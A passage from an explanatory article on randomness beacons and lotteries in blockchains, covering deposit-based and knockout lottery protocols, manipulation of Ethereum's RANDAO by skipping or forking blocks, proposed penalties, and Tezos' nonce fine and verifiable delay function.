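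Alice has to put up four coins, Bob seven and Carol six. The total is 17 coins, compared with 21 (bets included) in the timed-commitment version. With ten players, the scheme locks up 549 coins instead of 910, about 40% less, but the total still grows with the cube of the number of players.

The scheme needs a number of transactions proportional to *n* rather than *n*², but players must reveal one after another. Bentov and Kumaresan give an example with one-hour rounds, which leave a cheat with 10% of Bitcoin's mining power a 0.1% chance of reversing a payment. At that pace, 100 players would need more than four days, with their deposits locked up throughout. Kumaresan, Vaikuntanathan and Vasudevan later made the protocol more efficient.

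At the time, anyone could invalidate a refund signed in advance. The refund identifies the deposit by its hash, which then also covered the deposit's signature, so rewriting that signature in an equivalent form changed the hash and made the refund useless. Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues found in experiments that such tampering was very easy (*On the Malleability of Bitcoin Transactions*). When they extended their lottery work to arbitrary two-party computations (2013), they had to assume a modified Bitcoin without this flaw.

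### Knockout lotteries

In *Zero-Collateral Lotteries in Bitcoin and Ethereum*, Miller and Bentov (2016) eliminate the deposits by turning the lottery into a knockout tournament. Each match is a commit-reveal draw between two players, and a player who doesn't reveal loses. The winner of the final takes the pot.

An honest player wins each match with a probability of at least one half, because an opponent who stays silent can only improve that player's chances. With eight players, winning the pot takes three matches, so an honest player's chance of winning it is at least 1/8. The players put up eight coins in all, compared with 456 under timed commitments.

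Pairing the players is essential because if all eight drew together under the skip rule, Carol could sacrifice one account to make another win. In a match, her silence can only benefit her opponent. If she owns both sides, one of her accounts would advance anyway. The players wait until each result is practically irreversible so that she can't change which account advances after seeing how the next match turns out.

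Miller and Bentov estimate that an eight-player tournament on Ethereum costs about a dollar in total transaction fees, at 2016 prices. On Bitcoin, before the tournament starts, the players have to sign every transaction it might need, and each transaction must name the exact earlier transactions whose coins it spends. A match can end in three ways on the blockchain, so a second-round match, which depends on two first-round matches, needs 3 × 3 = 9 prepared versions. A third-round match needs nine versions for every combination of its two feeder matches' versions, which makes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

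Miller and Bentov give the solution to this recurrence as 9^ℓ for level ℓ, counting from zero, but that gives only 81 for the third round. The correct solution for the final is 3^(*n* − 2), which fits their conclusion that the work grows exponentially. Sixteen players would need about 4.8 million versions of the final alone. Only a handful of these transactions reach the blockchain, but every player must sign all of them. Anyone who then refuses to pay in forces the others to start again.

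This version also depends on SegWit, an upgrade that removes signatures from the hash, which fixes the flaw in refunds. SegWit was awaiting deployment when Miller and Bentov wrote, and Bitcoin activated it in 2017. Miller and Bentov propose a new instruction, MULTIINPUT, that would let one signed transaction accept any of several inputs. The preparation would then grow only with *n*², but each round would take twice as long. With six blocks of confirmation per step, an eight-player lottery would take about six hours without the instruction and 12 with it.

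Bartoletti and Zunino (2016), in *Constant-deposit multiparty lotteries on Bitcoin*, independently developed a similar tournament. Players choose a deposit, which can be zero and doesn't grow with the number of players. An attacker who interferes with the payouts loses money on average if the deposit is positive. If it is zero, an attacker can alter an honest player's odds of winning the pot, but the honest player still doesn't lose money on average. The protocol requires changing Bitcoin's signatures so that they no longer cover the reference to the earlier transaction. Each round takes up to six confirmations in sequence, so eight players, who need three rounds, could take up to 18 hours if each confirmation takes an hour.

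| Lottery | Deposit per player beyond the bet | Transactions on the blockchain | Rounds | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | *n*(*n* − 1) bets | grows with *n*² | constant | Bitcoin as of 2013 |
| Bentov and Kumaresan | grows with *n*² | grows with *n* | grows with *n* | Bitcoin with reliable refunds |
| Bartoletti and Zunino | constant, possibly zero | grows with *n* | grows with log *n* | a new signature option |
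| Miller and Bentov, Bitcoin | zero | grows with *n* | grows with log *n* | SegWit and exponential preparation |
| Miller and Bentov, Ethereum | zero | grows with *n* | grows with log *n* | Ethereum |

More recent tournaments are also more flexible. *Tyche* (Kniep and Wattenhofer, 2024) allows any number of players, tickets of different sizes and several prizes, and still requires no deposits. If a player with three tickets meets a player with one, the first wins three times out of four, and the winner carries all four tickets into the next round.

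### Bets from outside the group

Kniep and Wattenhofer explain that such lotteries get around Cleve's theorem by allowing bias in only one direction. A player can lower her own chances of winning and raise someone else's, but not the reverse. This bias is harmless unless a player has a reason to lose.

Suppose Carol meets Alice in the first round of an eight-player tournament, and an outside bet pays Carol 1,000 coins if Alice wins the lottery. Alice reveals her number, and Carol sees that revealing her own would eliminate Alice. If Carol reveals it, she has a one-in-four chance of winning eight coins, worth two coins on average. If she stays silent, Alice advances and has a one-in-four chance of winning the lottery, so Carol's bet is worth 250 coins on average. Any bet that pays more than eight coins makes it profitable for Carol to lose deliberately.

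The compensation lotteries have the same limit, because their deposits depend only on the jackpot. In the three-player game with timed commitments, if Carol stays silent, she loses six coins in deposits and at most the three-coin pot. She would accept that loss to prevent a result that loses her 1,000 coins elsewhere. A closed group can agree not to place side bets, or at least judge whether anyone is likely to, but a public beacon's operators can do neither.

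A beacon also couldn't compensate its users the way these lotteries compensate players. Each participant would need a separate deposit towards every user whom a missing number might harm, and nobody has a list of those users. Even with such a list, compensation wouldn't supply the missing number.

A lottery can avoid deposits by using the hash of a future block to draw its result, as the one by Ferreira and colleagues does, but this gives the block's producer some influence over the draw. Miller and Bentov describe how a miner in Ethereum's original design could exploit this by holding back a block that gave an unwanted result and having it included later as an "uncle" block. Uncle blocks still earned 80% of the normal reward, so changing the result cost the miner a fifth of one block reward, however large the jackpot.

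## Ethereum's validator beacon and the price of a missed block

In September 2022, Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, who each lock up at least 32 ETH for the right to produce blocks. Their blocks also feed a randomness beacon that takes its name and basic idea from the RANDAO contract. A validator who tampers with this beacon by withholding a block keeps the entire stake and loses only what that block would have earned.

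Ethereum's slots last 12 seconds, and 32 of them make up an epoch of 6.4 minutes. The beacon's output determines which validator may propose a block in each slot, so anyone who can influence it can get to propose more blocks. Smart contracts can also read the output, so a lottery can use it to choose a winner.

### One valid contribution per block

*Randomness*, a chapter of Ben Edgington's book *Upgrading Ethereum* (2023), explains how each block changes the beacon's value. The proposer signs the number of the current epoch with a private key and puts the signature in the block. Every other computer on the network checks the signature against the proposer's public key, hashes it, and combines the hash with the old value by XOR:

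*R*(new) = *R*(old) XOR hash(signature of the epoch number).

Only one signature is valid for a given key and epoch number, so a proposer can't try different contributions and pick the best. Nobody else can compute the signature in advance, because that requires the private key. The public key therefore serves as the commitment, and the signature is the reveal. Copying someone else's contribution, which worked on the RANDAO contract, fails here because each signature must match the proposer's own key.

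Early designs used what Edgington calls a hash onion. Each validator would have hashed a secret number thousands of times, registered the final hash, and revealed one layer per block. This caused a problem when a block failed to make it into the chain, because everyone had already seen the layer it revealed. A 2026 draft proposal, *EIP-8321*, would bring back hash chains so that the beacon no longer depends directly on the type of signature it uses now. Like those signatures, a hash chain gives each proposer only one valid value, which the proposer could still withhold.

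Under the skip rule, the beacon's value stays the same when a proposer publishes no block. At the end of each epoch, Ethereum hashes the value with the epoch number and uses the result to pick the proposers for the epoch after next. A proposer in the middle of an epoch gains nothing by skipping, because a later honest signature will change the value unpredictably. The proposer in the last slot, however, can compute the results of publishing and skipping before deciding which to do.

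### Two slots, four results

Suppose Carol runs a staking pool with a quarter of all validators, and two of them have slots 30 and 31, the last two of the epoch (numbering starts at 0). After slot 29, she knows the beacon's current value and both of her own signatures, so she can work out who would propose two epochs later in each of the four cases, depending on which of her two blocks she publishes. The results might look like this.

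| Slot 30 | Slot 31 | Blocks she gives up | Slots she gets two epochs later | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| publish | publish | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| publish | skip | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| skip | publish | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| skip | skip | 2 | 10 | 8 |

She does best to publish in slot 30 and skip slot 31, which earns her two blocks more than honest behaviour.

An attacker who holds the last *k* slots of an epoch, called the tail, can choose among 2^*k* results. A pool with a quarter of the stake has a tail of at least one slot in a quarter of all epochs and at least two in a sixteenth. It gets eight slots per epoch on average, and a single draw gives it ten or more about 26% of the time. With a two-slot tail it can choose among four draws, and Wahrstätter (2023) calculates in *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation* that the chance of at least one giving ten or more slots is about 70%.

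The two slots must belong to different validators. If one validator held both, it would sign the same epoch number twice, and the two identical contributions would cancel out. One validator rarely holds both, since Ethereum had more than a million validators in 2024.

Lido, the largest staking service, had the last eight slots in epoch 184869. It published all eight blocks and got seven slots two epochs later. Wahrstätter simulated all 256 combinations of publishing and skipping those blocks, and found that skipping four particular blocks would have given Lido 16 slots, or a net 12 after subtracting the four skipped. Lido couldn't easily have done this, because its validators belonged to about 30 independent operators, who would have had to cooperate within minutes.

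### What a skipped block costs

Ethereum slashes validators for signing contradictory blocks or votes. *Part 2* of an earlier edition of Edgington's book also lists fines for missing certain votes on other validators' blocks. There is no fine for missing a block, so a validator that skips one loses only the income from that block.

The income consists of a reward that the protocol pays in newly created ETH and fees that users pay to have their transactions included. Fee income also includes maximal extractable value (MEV), which is what a proposer can earn by choosing, ordering or leaving out transactions, for example by putting a profitable trade of their own ahead of everyone else's.

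A validator that skips a typical block loses about 0.07 ETH, or 0.2% of the minimum stake. The protocol's reward for proposing accounts for about 0.043 ETH of this, according to Rated's *PBS Landscape*. That figure is from April 2024, but the reward changes only slowly with the number of validators. The rest is fees and MEV, which can be estimated from a validator's daily earnings. Figment, which runs validators for investors, reports that a validator with 32 ETH earned a median of 0.001955 ETH a day in protocol rewards in the second quarter of 2026. Fees and MEV made up about 6% of all rewards, which implies about 0.000125 ETH a day. Such a validator proposes a block only every six or seven months, according to Figment's *Execution Layer Rewards vs. Consensus Layer Rewards*, so fees and MEV come to roughly 0.025 ETH per block.

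In Rated's 2024 data, most blocks earned an average of 0.22 ETH, so the amount a validator loses by missing a block has fallen by about two thirds. This hardly changes the incentive to skip blocks in order to win more of them, since the extra blocks are worth less too, but it makes rigging a lottery that uses the beacon cheaper.

The cost of missing a block also varies between validators and between blocks. Most proposers use MEV-Boost, software that auctions the right to fill their block to specialist builders. Flashbots reports Wahrstätter's recent finding that these blocks still pay three to four times as much as those validators build themselves. According to *Ethereum Mega MEV Events* (2026), the median MEV over a few days around 1 February 2026 was 0.0175 ETH per block, but five blocks paid between 50 and 69 ETH. A proposer would normally see the bid before deciding whether to publish,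 so a manipulator can withhold low-value blocks and publish the valuable ones.

### The best a strategic pool can do

Carol's table counts only the slots in one later epoch. A good draw may also give her the last slots of that epoch, which would give her another chance to manipulate the beacon. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) computed the best strategy accounting for both effects, assuming that every block is worth the same and everyone else is honest.

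They model the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard method for decisions that affect the choices available later. The attacker's position depends only on the length of the current tail, because earlier slots give no control. For each possible result, let *i* be the number of blocks she must skip, *t* the length of the tail she would get, *c* the number of her other slots in that epoch, and *v*(*t*) the long-run value of having a tail of length *t*. She picks the result with the highest

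*c* + *t* − *i* + *v*(*t*).

The computer starts with a guess at the values *v*(*t*), works out the best choices, recalculates the values from those choices, and repeats until nothing changes. This took fewer than ten rounds on a laptop.

For an attacker with 20% of the stake, a tail of one slot is worth 0.90 blocks and a tail of two is worth 1.66. Suppose publishing would give her seven slots and no tail, while skipping one block would give her seven slots, including a tail of two. Skipping loses her one block now, but its total value is 7 − 1 + 1.66 = 7.66, compared with 7 for publishing, so she should skip.

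An attacker with 10% of the stake can propose 10.19% of all blocks, and one with 30% can propose 31.45%. Even an attacker with 1% gains slightly, proposing 1.001%. A year has about 2.6 million slots, so the attacker with 10% would get some 4,900 extra blocks a year. At 0.07 ETH each, these would be worth about 350 ETH, on top of the roughly 18,400 ETH it would earn by proposing honestly.

Simpler strategies capture much of this gain. Edgington considered only the final slot of each epoch and looked one epoch ahead. Alpturer and Weinberg put the gain from this strategy at 2.99% for a staker with 25% of the stake, compared with 4.09% for the best strategy.

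The advantage doesn't compound unless the attacker already has close to a majority of the stake. Edgington calculated the expected length of an attacker's tail if she uses each one only to make the next as long as possible. With less than about half the stake, she can expect her tail to shrink from one epoch to the next. With more than half, she would eventually control every slot, but she could then attack the blockchain more directly.

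### When some blocks are worth more than others

In *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) dropped the assumption that every block is worth the same. Their method takes two functions as input: the expected income from any pattern of published and skipped blocks in the tail, and the expected income from the attacker's slots in the rest of an epoch, where honest validators fill the gaps.

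With such varied rewards, exact calculation becomes impractical, so they estimate the outcomes from 100 million random samples for each tail length. For tails longer than seven slots, which are rare, one calculation assigns a value of zero and another assigns the highest possible value. The true optimum lies between the two results, apart from a small sampling error.

One of their models covers income that passes to the next block. If Carol skips slot 30, a profitable trade she could have included may still be available in slot 31. Some protocol rewards also roll over, because the next block can include votes that the missing one would have carried. In past data, a block after a single missed slot earned roughly twice the usual protocol reward. The model assumes that 60% of a skipped block's income is lost and 40% rolls over, so skipping costs less for someone who also has the next slot.

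The other two models concern runs of consecutive blocks.

- **Smooth model.** A run of *k* blocks pays *k*√*k*, so four in a row are worth eight single blocks. The reasoning comes from trading between exchanges. A trade has to earn more than its fees, and a proposer with several blocks in a row can wait for the price gap to grow large enough.
- **Threshold model.** A run of fewer than five blocks pays one unit per block, and a run of five or more pays an extra ten units. This represents an attack on a lending service that relies on an average price over several blocks. Someone who controls enough of them can distort the average and force other people's loans into liquidation.

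The table shows how much more the best strategy earns than honest behaviour. Ranges show where the two calculations differ.

| Stake | All blocks worth the same | 40% of income rolls over | Bonus for five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 5.1–5.2% | 10.3–10.6% |

In the smooth model, a pool with 15% of the stake gains 3.2%, compared with 2.7% when all blocks are worth the same.

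Rollover makes little difference at any of these sizes. The bonus doubles the gain for a 30% pool but hardly changes it for a 10% pool, which seldom gets five blocks in a row whatever it does. Alpturer and colleagues describe both multi-block models as illustrations, not estimates. Systematic profit from consecutive blocks is weak on Ethereum today, and they chose the run of five and the bonus of ten as examples. Validators also rarely miss slots, so there is little direct evidence on how much MEV rolls over.

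Alpturer and colleagues model an attacker who decides based on average income. A real attacker could look at the bids for her current block before deciding, and they say this adaptive strategy might do even better.

### Removing someone else's block

So far, Carol has influenced the beacon only by leaving out her own blocks. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues show in *Forking the RANDAO* that a large pool can also remove an honest validator's block. When the chain splits in two, validators follow the branch with more votes, and an attacker can exploit this by voting for a block that nobody else has seen.

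Suppose Carol has a share *α* of the stake. Her validators hold slot 30 and the first slot of the next epoch, and Bob, who is honest, has slot 31.

1. Carol builds her block for slot 30 but keeps it secret. Her validators vote for it, which gives it a weight of *α*. The others see an empty slot.
2. Bob publishes his block in slot 31, on top of the one from slot 29. Honest validators vote for it with a weight of 1 − *α*. Carol's validators vote for her secret block again.
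3. In the next slot, Carol publishes the secret block with a new one on top. Ethereum temporarily gives a punctual new block extra weight equal to 40% of the stake, so her branch has 2*α* + 0.4.

Carol's branch wins if 2*α* + 0.4 is at least 1 − *α*, so she needs at least 20% of the stake. Bob's block then drops out of the chain, and his signature no longer counts towards the beacon. Carol keeps both her blocks and can take the valuable transactions from Bob's. The protocol doesn't punish her, because network delays sometimes cause such splits.

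She takes some risk, because she must hide her first block before she sees Bob's signature. If his contribution favours her, she can still build on his block, but she then loses the one she hid.

Nagy and colleagues searched for good strategies that combine forking with skipping, considering the last six slots of an epoch and the first two of the next. They can't prove that their strategies are the best possible.

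| Stake | Share of blocks, skipping only | Share of blocks, skipping and forking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 25% | 26.02% | 26.61% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 35% | 36.97% | 40.29% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |

Forking almost doubles the advantage of a validator with 30% of the stake, who would manipulate the beacon in 38% of epochs. Half of those attacks would remove honest validators' blocks. Other users would also notice, because the transactions in those blocks would disappear from the chain until another block included them.

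An attacker may care more about one particular slot than about the total number of slots it gets. For example, a popular token sale can make a block at a known time very valuable. Wahrstätter found that a pool with 25% of the validators and a tail of two could get any one of 23 of the 32 slots in the later epoch by choosing among its four results. In *Slot a la carte*, Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025) warn that staking companies might collude temporarily when they foresee a lucrative slot. They report in their forum summary, *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, that repeated skipping and forking considerably lower the stake an attacker needs to secure a chosen slot.

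### Has anyone done it?

Large pools have had many opportunities to manipulate the beacon but seem not to have used them. Nagy and colleagues examined blocks from September 2022 to October 2024. In 47,694 epochs, Lido alone could have manipulated the beacon by skipping blocks. In 12,883 epochs, it published every block in its tail even though skipping at least one would have earned it more.

A missed block is hard to judge on its own. If Carol skips slot 31, her signature never becomes public, so nobody can compute the result she avoided. Deliberate skipping would show up only over time, because a pool that skips for profit should get unusually many slots two epochs after its misses. In 80 epochs, Lido missed a block in its tail, and it got 746 slots in the epochs two later, slightly fewer than the 752 expected by chance. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs a large pool, had 71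 such epochs and got 222 slots, compared with an expected 228.

These samples are small, but a much larger one supports the same conclusion. If pools often skipped blocks to avoid a bad draw, then after epochs in which they published every block, they would receive more slots than expected by chance. Nagy and colleagues tested this for seven pools and found no significant difference from chance for any of them. Alpturer and Weinberg found no increase in missed blocks near the end of the epoch. Validators missed about 0.95% of blocks overall, with more misses in the first three slots, probably because their proposers had less time to prepare.

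Forking leaves clearer evidence, since the removed block is public and anyone can recompute the result with its signature included. Nagy and colleagues found two cases in which a fork by Lido's validators displaced an honest block near the end of an epoch. In both, Lido got eight slots instead of seven. Two cases in two years don't suggest a deliberate policy.

The 32 ETH stakes can't explain this restraint, because skipping doesn't put them at risk. The modest gain may partly explain it. Wahrstätter estimated that Coinbase could have gained seven blocks in one week of July 2023, on top of about 3,500 expected, if it had made full use of its tails of two or more slots.

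Reputation may also matter. Wahrstätter expects that users would detect large-scale manipulation and might respond with social slashing, in which the community agrees to change the software to confiscate the offender's stake. The stake would then serve as a deposit against manipulation, but its forfeiture would depend on a collective decision. Nagy and colleagues doubt that a decentralised community could easily agree on such a penalty or enforce it.

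### A lottery with a 100-ether jackpot

Validators have a much stronger incentive to bias the beacon when contracts use its output. Edgington considers the bias tolerable for choosing proposers but potentially more serious for a large lottery, and Wahrstätter gives a similar warning about casinos.

Suppose a lottery has a jackpot of 100 ETH and draws the winner using the beacon's value in a particular block. Carol owns 10% of the tickets, and one of her validators proposes the last block before the draw. She knows which value the draw will use if she publishes the block and which it will use if she skips it, so she can choose whichever makes her win. Her chance of winning rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, adding 9 ETH to her expected winnings.

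She skips her block only when doing so would turn a losing draw into a winning one. This happens in 9% of draws, so at 0.07 ETH per missed block, cheating costs her an average of 0.006 ETH per draw. When the opportunity arises, she gives up 0.07 ETH to win 100 ETH. Under the skip rule, the penalty has to match the whole value at stake, but the jackpot is about 1,400 times the current penalty. Even a penalty of her validator's full 32 ETH stake would be less than a third of the jackpot.

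The lottery's main protection is that Carol must hold the last slot before the draw to rig it. A pool with 10% of the stake holds that slot for one draw in ten. The owner of a single validator almost never holds it, but can find out at least one full epoch ahead when they will. If the lottery is still selling tickets then, the owner can buy some and rig the draw.

One reply to Wahrstätter's post suggests closing ticket sales well before the draw, for example 16 epochs (about 100 minutes), so that no buyer knows who will propose the crucial block. A large pool could still buy tickets for every draw and wait until it happens to get that slot, and whoever gets the slot could sell their influence to a ticket holder. The reply calls such a market complicated and risky for both sides, though a smart contract could remove some of the risk by holding the payment until the validator delivers.

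A proposer may be able to influence the draw without missing a block, in which case no fine for missed blocks would deter the proposer. Someone has to send a transaction to trigger the draw, and Entropy Oracle's *Security Discussion* points out that a proposer can leave this transaction out and publish the rest of the block. The draw then happens in the next block, with a value that the proposer already knows.

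### Fining every missed block

*Missed Slot Penalties* (Resnick, 2024) proposed a fine for missing a block, though not to protect the beacon. A bug in a relay, a service that passes blocks from builders to proposers, had recently caused nine missed blocks. Resnick also wanted to discourage proposers from publishing as late as possible to collect more MEV, because they sometimes wait too long and miss the slot.

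Ethereum users pay a base fee for each unit of gas, a measure of the computation a transaction uses, and the protocol destroys this money. Proposers never receive the base fees, so they don't lose them by missing a block, even though the fees roughly measure what the block was worth to users. Resnick suggested a fine of 15 million times the base fee per unit of gas, because blocks at the time contained about 15 million units on average.

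The strongest objection in the discussion concerned people who run a single validator at home. One participant noted that the base fees in a block had averaged about 0.5 ETH since September 2022 but had sometimes reached 16 ETH in that period, and had exceeded 200 ETH in 2021. Validators currently lose very little for short periods offline, whereas a home staker whose connection failed at the wrong moment could lose much or all of their stake.

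The base fee also posed a technical problem, because it belongs to the software that processes transactions, which Ethereum keeps largely separate from the software that manages validators. Other participants therefore preferred a fixed fine, such as 0.1 ETH or the protocol reward for a full block. Supporters of the original proposal replied that a fixed fine would be too small when the network is busy, which is when missed blocks do the most harm.

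A fine that follows the base fee would also protect the beacon less evenly than a fixed one. At 0.5 ETH, the fine would raise the cost of skipping a block from 0.07 to 0.57 ETH, and Carol would need at least nine extra blocks to make a profit. But the base fee can fall almost to zero when few people are using the network. Carol would then lose little more than a block's normal income by skipping it, and she would still earn the protocol reward for each slot she gained.

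### A fine for the end of the epoch

Alpturer and colleagues designed a fine specifically against manipulation. It applies only to the last eight slots of an epoch and rises towards the end, where skipping gives the most control. It also rises with the number of misses. Number the slots backwards, so that the last one is *j* = 0, and let *C* be the number of missed slots among the last eight. The total fine is

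*κ* × (1 + *C*/8) × the sum of (8 − *j*)/8 over all missed slots,

where *κ* sets the overall level.

| Missed slots | Fine |
|---|---|
| Only the eighth from the end | 0.14*κ* |
| Only the last | 1.125*κ* |
| The last two | 2.34*κ* |
| All of the last eight | 9*κ* |

Suppose *κ* equals the income from one block. If Carol skips the last slot, she loses the income from that block and pays a fine worth the income from 1.125 blocks, so she needs at least three extra blocks, instead of two, to profit. If she skips the last two slots, she needs at least five.

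A fine of this size makes manipulation less profitable but doesn't eliminate it, because an exceptionally good draw can still outweigh the cost. Alpturer and colleagues therefore look for the slashing threshold, the smallest *κ* at which the best strategy earns no more than a small tolerance *ε* above honest behaviour. This threshold rises with the attacker's stake and with the kinds of income that make manipulation more profitable.

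They calculated the threshold only for stakes between 5% and 10%, which leaves out the largest pools, the ones with the most to gain. Nagy and colleagues put the biggest at 28.1% of the stake. A pool of that size can also fork, which could get honest validators fined. In the example above, Bob's removed block leaves slot 31 empty in the final chain, so the protocol would fine him 1.125*κ* unless it made an exception, while Carol, who caused the gap, would not be fined.

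For small stakers, the fine is much milder than a flat one. They miss roughly 1–2% of their slots by accident, at random points in the epoch, and three quarters of these misses fall outside the last eight slots and cost nothing. Averaged over all 32 slots, an isolated accidental miss costs about 0.16*κ*, compared with *κ* under a flat fine. Someone with one validator proposes about twice a year and would expect to miss a block only once in several decades.

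The fine would do little to protect lotteries. A contract can read the beacon in any slot, and a proposer who skips slot 15 to rig a draw in slot 16 would pay nothing extra. To deter rigging near the end of the epoch, *κ* would have to be close to the size of the jackpot, so an accidental miss in the last slot could cost a validator more than its entire stake.

### Longer epochs

Ethereum could also reduce manipulation by making epochs longer. Each epoch has only one tail, so Carol would have fewer opportunities per block. Each opportunity would affect more slots, but her share of them would vary less. With a quarter of the stake, she would expect 8 slots out of 32, typically give or take 2.4, or 32 out of 128, give or take 4.9. Choosing the best of several draws would therefore give her a smaller percentage gain.

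Alpturer and Weinberg compared epochs of 16, 32, 64 and 128 slots and found that the advantage shrinks as epochs get longer, although rounding errors make the figures for more than 32 slots less certain. The 2026 study found the same pattern for a 35% staker in all its income models. It calls longer epochs a partial remedy because some advantage remains at any length. Longer epochs would not help a lottery, because Carol's power over a draw depends on who proposes the blocks just before it.

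Edgington regards a verifiable delay function as the long-term solution, but Ethereum had no active plan to add one when he wrote.

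## Tezos: forfeited rewards and a delay function

Tezos, another blockchain whose block producers stake money, uses the kind of delay function that Ethereum lacks. A 2022 upgrade introduced it, according to Tezos' *Protocol Kathmandu*. Before then, the chain relied on commit-reveal and a fine for failing to reveal. It still uses both, but now also runs the combined result through the delay function.

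### The fine for an unrevealed nonce

Block producers on Tezos are called bakers, and a random seed determines who bakes each block. Blocks have taken six seconds since the upgrade described in Tezos' *Faster Blocks, Stronger Security, Improved Storage* (2026), so a cycle of about a day has roughly 14,400 blocks.

Tezos' *Randomness generation* explains where the seed comes from. The baker of every 112th block commits to a secret 256-bit number, the nonce, by including its hash in the block. This produces about 128 commitments per cycle. In the next cycle, these bakers have the first 400 blocks, or 40 minutes, to reveal their nonces. The protocol hashes the revealed nonces together with the previous seed and, under the skip rule, leaves out any that are missing. The new seed takes effect two full cycles later.

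Reveals cost nothing to send and don't compete with ordinary transactions for space. One block has room for 132 of them, enough for a whole cycle's nonces. An attacker therefore can't make a victim miss the deadline by bidding up fees, as was possible with the RANDAO contract.

A baker who fails to reveal loses all their rewards for attesting (voting for other bakers' blocks) in that cycle, but keeps their security deposit and baking rewards. This is still harsher than Ethereum's rule, under which a validator who skips a block loses only that block's income.

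Attesting rewards have a weight of 10,240 out of 22,757, or 45%, in the formula that divides up newly created tez, the chain's currency, according to Tezos' *Adaptive Issuance*. Stakers were earning about 8.4% a year in mid-2026, as Tezos' *Two Years of Adaptive Issuance* reports. The fine, which equals one day's attesting rewards, is therefore about 0.01% of the stake. On a stake of one million tez, that is roughly 100 tez, or $60 at the January 2026 price of $0.59 given by Zhang (2026) in *Tezos XTZ Activates 20th Upgrade Tallinn With 6-Second Blocks*.

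A baker who forfeits attesting rewards may not bear the whole loss, because the Tezos source code normally splits those rewards between the baker and the people who stake with them.

### One fine against two seeds

Suppose Carol is the last baker to reveal her nonce. She can compare how many blocks she would get to bake with and without it. The seed affects only her baking income, because the protocol pays attesting rewards in proportion to expected participation.

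The baking rewards for a block have the same total weight, 10,240, as its attesting rewards. Carol's fine therefore equals her average baking income for a cycle, excluding transaction fees. With a share *α* of the stake, she gets 14,400*α* blocks on average, with a standard deviation of √(14,400*α*(1 − *α*)). The better of two independent draws averages about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

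| Share of stake | Fine, in block rewards | Average gain from the better of two seeds, in blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 | 2 |
| 1% | 144 | 7 |
| 10% | 1,440 | 20 |

With 1% of the stake, Carol would withhold only if the other seed gave her more than 144 extra blocks. The number of blocks she gets typically differs by about 17 between two seeds, so she would practically never withhold.

A baker with 10% of the stake has about 13 nonces per cycle and can choose among 2¹³ = 8,192 seeds if she reveals all of them last. The fine is the same whether she withholds one nonce or all 13, but the best of those seeds would give her only about 137 extra blocks on average, worth less than a tenth of what she would forfeit.

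The fine is too small to deter the smallest bakers. A baker who expects 0.3 blocks per cycle would give up 0.3 block rewards and might gain a whole block. But such a baker can commit a nonce only about once a year, and must also be the last to reveal for this to work.

Outside bets are a bigger problem. If Carol has staked a million tez and can win 1,000 tez on a bet about the seed, a fine of 100 tez won't stop her.

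The original fine was much weaker. Early Tezos documentation set it at the rewards and fees of the block that contained the commitment. The block's reward was 16 tez, and its 512-tez deposit was not at risk. A cycle then had 4,096 blocks, so a baker with 1% of the stake could expect 41 of them, and the number it received under two different seeds differed by about seven on average. The last revealer could profit in more than 40% of cases by giving up one block's income.

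That rule remained in force for years. The code of Hangzhou, the eleventh protocol version, still recorded the rewards and fees attached to each unrevealed nonce, as the Tezos package documentation shows. The next version, Ithaca, changed the consensus algorithm and the reward system in April 2022, according to Tezos' *History of amendments*. The current fine probably dates from that change.

### A result that arrives too late to use

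The delay function deals with outside bets as it does in the dealer-based beacon by Abidha and colleagues, by hiding the result until it is too late to withhold. In Tezos' *Updating Randomness*, the developers explain that they replaced a fast hash with a long computation so that no participant could anticipate the next seed. (*Commit-Reveal²* instead randomises who goes last.)

The computation consists of repeated squaring. Starting from an input *x*, the computer squares it *T* times to get

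*y* = *x*^(2^*T*).

For *T* = 3, the steps are *x*², *x*⁴ and *x*⁸. Each squaring needs the previous result, so splitting the work among many computers doesn't make it faster. The squaring is done in a group, a set whose elements can be multiplied without leaving the set, so that the values don't keep growing.

Anyone who knows how many elements the group has can take a shortcut by first reducing the enormous exponent 2^*T* to a small one. Tezos uses class groups, whose size nobody knows how to compute in a reasonable time. Another option is to multiply modulo the product of two secret primes, but whoever knows the primes can take the shortcut.

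Checking the answer is quick. The solver and the checker both hash *x* and *y* to obtain a prime number ℓ. Dividing 2^*T* by ℓ gives a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*. The solver publishes *π* = *x*^*q*, and the checker verifies that

*π*^ℓ × *x*^*r* = *y*.

This holds for a correct answer because *q*ℓ + *r* = 2^*T*. The checker computes powers using only the small exponents ℓ and *r*, so the check takes a tiny fraction of the original work.

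On Tezos, the input is the hash of the revealed nonces and the previous seed, and *T* is 2.4 billion. Suppose everyone except Carol reveals at the start of the cycle. She then has 40 minutes to run the function on both possible inputs, which she can do on two machines at once. Each machine would have to perform a million squarings per second to finish before her deadline. If they are slower, she has to decide whether to reveal before she knows either result, and withholding still costs her the fine.

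The function must also finish before the cycle ends. After the reveal window closes, 14,000 blocks remain, or 23 hours and 20 minutes, so a computer must perform about 29,000 squarings per second to finish in time. The design works if no attacker reaches a million squarings per second and at least one willing participant reaches 29,000.

Anyone can run the computation and publish the output with its proof. The protocol then hashes the output together with the combined nonces to get the final seed. It pays a tip for the first correct output and discards later ones. The formula in *Adaptive Issuance* sets the tip at about 1% of the full reward for baking a block, or around 0.04 tez (two cents) before an adjustment for current issuance.

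### What happens if nobody computes it

If no valid output appears by the end of the cycle, the protocol uses the combined nonces as the seed. This fallback keeps the chain running but makes the last-revealer attack possible again in two ways.

One option is for Carol to withhold her nonce, hoping that nobody will publish an output and she will get the fallback seed she chose. She would be fined for this, and the fine is large enough to deter a baker who only wants more blocks.

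The other way doesn't require Carol to withhold a nonce. Everyone knows the fallback seed once the reveal window closes. If Carol is the only person running the delay function, she eventually learns the other seed. She can then publish the output to select that seed, or keep quiet so that the fallback is used. There is no fine for keeping quiet, so she would lose only two cents.

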